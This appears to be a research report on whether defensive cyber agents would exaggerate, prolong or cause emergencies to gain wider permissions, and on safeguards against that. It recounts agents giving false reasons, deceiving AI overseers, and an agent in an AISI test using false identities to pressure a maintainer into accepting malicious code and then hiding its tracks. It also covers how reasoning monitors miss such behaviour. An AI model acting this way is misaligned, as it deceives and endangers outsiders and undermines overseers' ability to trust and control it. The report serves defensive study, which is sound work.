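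Nobody told the agents to deceive. Alice's agent could have refused to give a reason, revealed the real one, or accepted the assignment with Bob. Yet of 140 agents based on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave a false or misleading reason. Some falsely claimed that their employee was better suited to the other task. Others cited a true consideration as if it were their real reason.

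These agents had a sympathetic motive and instructions to protect private information, and most people would forgive Alice for telling the same lie. A defensive agent could also have a sympathetic motive if it believed that wider permissions would save the company from an attack. Without saying anything false, it could get an analyst to grant emergency permissions by listing every way a routine scan resembled an intrusion and leaving out that similar scans arrive every day.

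Explicit instructions again made a large difference. About 71% of agents revealed the real reason when the prompt didn't mention confidentiality, compared with 29% when it included a moderate confidentiality instruction and 1% when it included a strong one. A strong instruction to report uncertainty might have a similar effect on threat reports, though this experiment didn't test one.

If another AI system grants the permission, it may be easy to mislead. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told agents to get a flawed proposal past an AI overseer that had a written policy to check it against. Telling agents to use deception raised the approval rate by an average of 31 percentage points across three settings, and telling them to use honest persuasion raised it by 19. These agents could keep trying after a rejection, while agents in the comparison group couldn't, which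 may explain part of the increase. The experiment doesn't measure whether agents would try to mislead an overseer without being told to.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, an agent tried to deceive a real person into giving it an approval during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse so that it could measure the most the models could do.

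AISI ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and material that this agent had left behind.

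In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The project's maintainers must approve such changes, so the agent researched them, created several false identities, and used these identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

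The maintainer was in much the same position as an analyst who decides whether to declare an emergency. The agent sought something for its task that the maintainer controlled, and it gave the maintainer false information to get it. But the agent didn't claim there was an emergency, and the maintainer wasn't its supervisor.

Greenblatt observed that the agents in the Hugging Face incident rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but this case makes that less reassuring. The obstacle for those agents was an automated scorer. In the AISI test it was a person, and under an emergency provision that requires human approval it would be the analyst.

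AISI gives several explanations. The agent kept looking for new routes to a difficult goal. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt made the agent wrongly believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders or deceive people, because evaluators hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training. Most of this fits the earlier finding that agents overstep more when the permitted route is closed. But a closed route doesn't explain every case, since some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

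AISI also can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, and the evidence so far is mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real person. But a defensive agent trained on thousands of simulated attacks could have the same doubt during a real one, and mislead a real analyst as a result.

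### "It hacks"

In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who sees the incident as another case of systems finding shortcuts to the goal they were given. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible, and she is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. The programmer Willison (2026) also focuses on the institute involved, which he describes as having accidentally attacked other organisations.

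Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, puts more weight on the choices the agents made. They repeatedly took actions their operators hadn't authorised when those actions looked useful. Similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, all of which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it, so he suspects it is hard to train away. He says the science is too immature to tell whether it is inevitable.

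Mitchell and Hobbhahn mostly disagree about what to emphasise. Mitchell's reading explains why this happened in a hacking test with the filters off. Taraz and colleagues make the related point that the largest incidents of 2026 all involved agents that already had an adversarial task. Their exception is a much smaller case from August, in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another member's reservation. Hobbhahn's reading better explains why agents went out of scope when they didn't need to.

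An emergency provision would be a concern on either view, because the company would be deliberately giving a capable agent more tools and access, often for a task that involves fighting an adversary. If Mitchell is right, the company could avoid much of the danger by limiting what emergency mode allows and clearly stating what the agent must not do, but if Hobbhahn is right, the agent might ignore those limits when they got in its way.

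### Would anyone notice?

People don't always check agents' permission requests closely. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 20.6% approved them by default, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without reading them carefully. An emergency request would stand out more than a routine one, but the person reviewing it would have less time to check it.

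A second AI system could monitor the agent's written reasoning for signs of dishonesty. But in the *Trilemma* experiment, agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that there was evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim wasn't false. A monitor looking for admissions of lying would miss these cases. It would be more likely to catch them if it checked whether the agent's conclusion followed from the evidence the agent had listed.

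Developers can also make this reasoning less informative by training against it. A 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, cited by Fayyazi and colleagues, found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning leads the model to obscure that reasoning.

A security company could easily make this mistake if it saw its agent reason that a higher severity rating would unlock useful permissions, and penalised the agent for writing this. The agent might learn to omit the thought but give the same rating. The company would do better to penalise unjustified ratings and leave the reasoning alone, so that it remains useful as evidence.

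Warning a monitor about what to look for helps a little. In *A Behavioural Framework*, Qwen3.5-27B's average failure rate fell from 32% to 30% when the monitor was told which kinds of evasion the model was best at. In the group of scenarios that includes the invented emergency, the rate fell from 22% to 17%.

Exaggeration is harder to check than the false reports that Guo and Fayyazi studied. A reviewer can check those reports against a log, which records whether the agent opened a file or changed a setting. But logs don't record how serious an ambiguous scan was, and the scan could have been a real threat even if no attack followed.

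A company may therefore be able to detect exaggeration only across many reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of an honest agent's high-severity reports are false alarms, compared with 40% of an exaggerating agent's. In 25 reports, the company should expect 7.5 false alarms from the honest agent and 10 from the exaggerating one. Chance alone typically moves the honest agent's count up or down by about 2.3, so the company couldn't tell the two apart. In 100 reports, the expected counts are 30 and 40, and the typical variation is about 4.6, so a difference of 10 is enough to raise reasonable suspicion. At one high-severity report a week, collecting 100 would take nearly two years.

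## Which properties make crisis manufacturing a realistic concern

A company can check its defensive agent beforehand for the properties that crisis manufacturing depends on, because it can't wait two years to find out whether the agent exaggerates emergencies.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* takes this approach to loss of control in general. It scores a model on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the three scores, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. Across 13 models, the overall score correlated strongly (0.84) with how often each model failed in simulated scenarios, and less strongly (0.57) when comparing individual scenarios. Because the prompts often supplied the motive, the score is better evidence of whether a model could carry out a harmful plan than of whether it would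 choose one.

Nine properties matter for emergency provisions. Some belong to the agent and others to the company's rules or network, so the same agent could be safe in one company and unsafe in another.

### What the agent stands to gain

To benefit from an emergency provision, an agent needs some influence over the threat or over the evidence for it. A company can measure its influence over the evidence by replaying past incidents without the agent's reports. If emergency mode would have started on the same occasions, the reports didn't affect when it started. The replay would miss indirect influence, though, such as setting the sensitivity of the sensors or deciding which logs to keep.

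An agent also has an incentive to manufacture a crisis only if emergency mode helps it achieve what it pursues. Developers can test this by running the same simulated attacks in normal and emergency modes and comparing the agent's scores. A small gap means a small incentive, at least for an agent that pursues its score. But agents sometimes take extra permissions for no apparent gain. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily privileged tool more than 30% of the time.

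An agent gains most from creating or exaggerating an emergency when its normal limits stop it from succeeding at all, and agents overstepped most often when they had no permitted way to do the task. A company can count how often its permission system refuses an action, how long approvals take, and how many incidents the agent fails to resolve as a result.

### What it knows, remembers and looks ahead to

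An agent seeking emergency powers has to know that they exist. Developers can compare its threat ratings with and without a description of those powers in its instructions. Hiding the powers isn't a promising defence, because models are good at working out their situation. *A Behavioural Framework* tested 13 models on finding monitoring scripts placed among other files and on recognising stages of a model's development. The models averaged 0.71 out of 1 on the two tests.

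An agent that exaggerates out of habit doesn't need to know about the provision to trigger it. Its false alarms suspend the same limits as crisis manufacturing would, although the habit isn't crisis manufacturing in the strict sense because the agent isn't exaggerating to gain autonomy.

To have a reason to manufacture a crisis, an agent needs a horizon longer than the delay between the trigger and the benefit. Developers could measure the horizon by running otherwise identical simulations in which the extra permissions arrive a minute, an hour or a day after the report. If the agent often exaggerates with a one-minute delay and never with a one-hour delay, its horizon is probably between the two. Some delays should run past the end of a training episode, in case the agent has picked up a longer-term goal. An agent that recognised the test might hide its interest in later benefits, so a lack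 of exaggeration at long delays wouldn't prove that its horizon is short.

Plans that take weeks also need something to carry them from one session to the next, such as memory or other agents. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes an agent that saves its own skills and found a way around the rules of its task environment. It used the bypass despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved it for later. Subsequent rounds of refinement improved it. An unreviewed memory was enough for this to happen without a long-term plan.

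This is a single reported incident, and agents rarely did anything similar in ordinary tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used seven tasks, one of which let agents leave hidden notes for future sessions. That task and three others together produced only 13 shortcuts in 960 runs. Developers can test the role of memory by wiping an agent's saved files and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

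### What would hold it back

Developers could measure an agent's honesty most directly by comparing its threat ratings with and without permissions at stake. To measure its concern for harm, they could offer it ways to raise its score that do increasing damage to staff or customers, and see where it stops. Checking whether it follows rules isn't enough, because an agent that breaks a rule can also misdescribe the violation. In one run by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as a "finance-approved credit transfer", though the researchers caution that such mismatches don't establish deliberate deception.

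An agent is less likely to misbehave if it expects to be caught and to face consequences. Parkinson and colleagues argue that agents have "no fear of audit", so limits on them need enforcement instead of deterrence. That may be too general, since the late o3 model that Højmark and colleagues tested became much more honest when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. Developers can tell an agent different things about audits and see whether its ratings change. They can measure the real chance of detection by planting exaggerated reports among genuine ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

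Causing a real crisis also takes skill and access. After the Hugging Face break-in and the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a company should assume that the best models have the skill. A defensive agent already has some access because it works inside the network, and switching off a safeguard is often easier than defending without one. For these models, a list of what the agent can change is probably more informative than another test of its hacking ability.

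### Which behaviours need which properties

In the table, "necessary" means that the behaviour would be impossible or pointless without the property, and "usually" means that it would be unlikely.

| Property | Exaggerating | Prolonging | Letting a threat grow | Causing a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon longer than the delay before the benefit | Necessary, but seconds may be enough | Necessary, but seconds may be enough | Necessary | Necessary |
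| Influence over the threat or the evidence | Necessary (evidence) | Necessary (either) | Necessary (either) | Necessary (threat) |
| Emergency mode helps the agent's objective | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Knowledge of the provision | Helps | Helps | Usually | Usually |
| Normal limits that block success | Helps | Helps | Usually | Usually |
| Weak honesty or weak concern for harm | Usually (honesty) | Usually (honesty) | Necessary (harm) | Necessary (harm) |
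| Low expected detection | Helps | Helps | Helps | Usually |
| Memory or coordination across episodes | Not needed | Helps | Helps | Usually |
| Capability to cause a real crisis | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Necessary |

Exaggeration strictly requires only that the agent supply much of the evidence for an emergency, that the emergency permissions help with its task, and that they arrive almost at once. Many emergency provisions would meet all three requirements, and even a slight weakness in honesty can then be enough for an agent to exaggerate.

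Causing a crisis requires all nine properties, or nearly all. Suppose, for illustration, that each property had an 80% chance of being present, independently of the others. The three that exaggeration requires would then all be present 51% of the time, and all nine 13% of the time. The chances aren't actually independent, because an agent capable enough to run a network for months can probably also find the provision, keep useful notes and do serious damage. As agents become more capable, safety will therefore depend more on their values, on the chance of detection, and on whether emergencies benefit them.

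### Three systems

The first case is a fixed threat classifier, which gives each event on the network a danger score and takes no actions. It has no objective that wider permissions could help it achieve, and those permissions would go to some other system. We can be very confident that none of the four behaviours is realistic here.

False alarms could still be common. If the network has a million events a day and the classifier wrongly treats one in 100,000 as an emergency, it will raise ten false alarms a day even with no incentive to do so. The classifier also has to stay fixed, because if the company chose new versions by how many attacks its defenders stopped, it would create an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied.

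*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that a defensive agent that can isolate machines or revoke credentials poses a different risk from a system that only recommends actions. An emergency provision narrows that difference, because a recommendation can lead to permission for those actions. The paper also warns that a person may approve an action without scrutiny when an agent has framed it as urgent.

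Suppose a language-model agent handles one incident at a time with no memory of earlier ones, its developers scored each incident separately, and an analyst grants it emergency permissions after reading its report. Exaggeration is a realistic concern because the report, the permissions and the resulting score all belong to the same incident. Prolonging the emergency is a realistic concern until the incident closes. For example, the agent might delay reporting that an intruder has left so that it can finish cleaning up with wider permissions.

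Letting a threat grow is less likely, since the delay usually lowers the agent's score for the same incident. Causing a crisis is less likely still, because the agent's work normally begins after an alarm and ends before a new crisis could benefit it. But the agent at the UK AI Security Institute was working on a single challenge when it began its campaign against an outside project, so short assignments don't rule out elaborate misconduct.

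We can be fairly confident in this ordering, but only moderately confident that such agents would exaggerate emergencies at all. They overstep more when normal methods fail, and they often misreport failures, but nobody has published a direct test of whether they exaggerate emergencies. How often they do so probably varies a lot between models, as their use of forbidden shortcuts did.

A persistent defender, responsible for the same network for months, could have all nine properties. It keeps notes, learns from experience how analysts respond to its reports, and has time to wait for a benefit. It could realistically exaggerate or prolong an emergency. It could just as realistically let a threat grow, which requires no sabotage and looks like caution. It could also cause a crisis, but it would have to care much less about harm than developers are aiming for.

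If the persistent defender valued its permissions and the company would withdraw them for months after discovering one lie, it would also have a reason to be honest that an agent handling a single incident lacks. It might therefore exaggerate less often but choose its occasions more carefully, which would make it harder to catch.

Predictions about this system deserve the least confidence. The tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used short tasks without long-running memory or coordination between agents, so the low rates they found may not apply to it. Exaggeration remains the safest prediction because it depends least on the properties that nobody has tested. The chance that the system would deliberately cause a crisis looks small, but there isn't enough evidence for a useful estimate.

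### Features of the provision

A company that buys a model can do little about its horizon or its values, but it can change the provision. Basing the trigger on evidence that the agent doesn't supply would remove most of the benefit of exaggerating. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a person deciding on a request should see facts held by the permission system, such as the agent's task and what it has requested, instead of the agent's own account. In their example, a malicious instruction hidden in public text leads a coding agent to request access to one private code repository after another. The owner gets a single combined request for 22 private repositories, which looks wrong whatever the agent says because its task was to summarise public bug reports.

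Requiring independent evidence of an emergency doesn't stop an agent from causing one or letting one develop. It could also delay the response, since the agent may be the first to notice an attack. One compromise is to let the agent's report trigger an independent check but not an emergency declaration.

Adding human approval may help less than hoped. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends that several people approve each use of break-glass access, that the accounts used for it have no permissions the rest of the time, and that each use immediately alert the security team.

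States of emergency provide some evidence on how much such hurdles matter. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters where constitutions made declaring one easier, but not more over political turmoil. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) found that 115 of 853 declarations were unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps partly because an extra requirement gives governments one more rule to break. A company can enforce such a requirement more directly than a constitution can, because its software can withhold the permissions until every approver has agreed.

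Automatic expiry makes an emergency harder to prolong, because the normal limits return unless somebody makes a case for extending it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the problem of "lingering authority", in which a permission granted for one subtask remains valid after the subtask ends. One system it reviews, PORTICO, issues permissions with a time limit and withdraws them as soon as the subtask ends.

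Parkinson and colleagues add a budget. Every minute of extra authority uses some of it up, more powerful permissions cost more, and repeated requests raise the price. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions. Over any period, this guarantees that

authority held × time ≤ starting budget + refills + top-ups approved by the owner.

Their illustrative budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. If emergency mode used 15 units a minute, an agent that kept declaring emergencies could stay in it for an hour without a break, and for at most 520 minutes (36%) of the first day. To get more time, it would have to persuade the owner to approve a top-up, so top-ups need independent evidence as much as the original trigger does.

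The proposal is untested. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that it limits how long an agent holds authority but not how much harm the agent does in that time. Stealing data, for example, can take seconds. An attacker could also use up the budget with decoys before starting the real attack.

Reviewing every use of emergency powers makes detection more likely, but the findings must also affect the agent's training or permissions. An agent that cares only about the current incident won't change its behaviour because of a review next week. The company could use the findings in later training or reduce the agent's budget after unjustified alarms. It should also review some incidents in which the agent didn't declare an emergency. Otherwise, only alarms could count against the agent, and it might learn not to report real attacks.

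Parkinson and colleagues suggest that if an agent keeps needing the same permission, the owner should consider making it permanent. This could fix rules that fit the work badly, like those at the hospital that Rostad and Edsberg studied. But an agent that regularly exaggerated its need would create the same pattern and could gain the permission permanently. Only uses that a reviewer has judged genuine should count as evidence of need.

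Finally, training shouldn't reward the agent for time spent in emergency mode or for the number of emergencies it handles. This is easy to arrange, but emergency mode would still be rewarded indirectly, because the extra permissions help the agent earn points for everything else.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove such indirect rewards. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. They stop counting whatever the agent gains by changing that part, rather than trying to write a better reward for it.

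In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under a path-specific objective, training scores each action as if the person were still on the path. The short way then earns nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it wasn't trying to bring about.

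Ordinary training scores an action a by the utility U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the state of the delicate part after that action. A path-specific objective replaces this with

U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the state that would have followed some default action ā. The action still gets credit for its other effects. By Everitt and colleagues' causal test, the agent then has no incentive to control the delicate part, because none of its influence on the score passes through it.

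For the cyber agent, the delicate part would be whether emergency mode is on, and its default could be set by the report of a simple, trusted classifier. Suppose the classifier wouldn't report an emergency for a routine scan. In the MONA example, a false alarm led to 12 points of later work and an honest report to 4. The path-specific objective simulates the later work in normal mode in both cases, so each report leads to 4 points and the false alarm gains nothing. MONA also removed this gain, but it left out all the later reward, while a path-specific objective leaves out only the effects that run through emergency mode. The agent can therefore still learn long plans for other parts of its work.

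In principle, this covers all four behaviours, because the extra permissions never count in the agent's favour, whether it gained them through a false report or a real crisis. But it doesn't correct flaws in the score that are unrelated to emergency mode. For example, giving the agent a point for each attack it stops still rewards it for letting attackers in.

It also makes the agent indifferent to emergency mode without making it honest. If its reports affect the score only by changing the mode, a true report and a false one score the same, so developers would have to reward accuracy separately. One of the main reasons to use a capable agent is that it can spot attacks the default classifier would miss, but the agent gets no credit for the permissions it unlocks by doing so.

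Removing the incentive doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated content recommendation, where users become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) counts predictable side effects as incentives for influence, because successful optimisation brings them about whether or not the agent aims at them. A cyber agent that scanned its own network aggressively might keep setting off the sensors and triggering emergencies it wasn't trying to cause.

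The calculation also requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had taken one action but received the permissions that a different action would have produced, which a company never observes in a real incident. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine these effects, although a simulation can. Developers who train on simulated attacks could therefore use the method, but its accuracy would be limited by how well their simulator models both attackers and analysts. They would also have to know every way the agent can affect the trigger. If they overlooked one, such as the agent's control over sensor settings, training could still reward the agent for using it.
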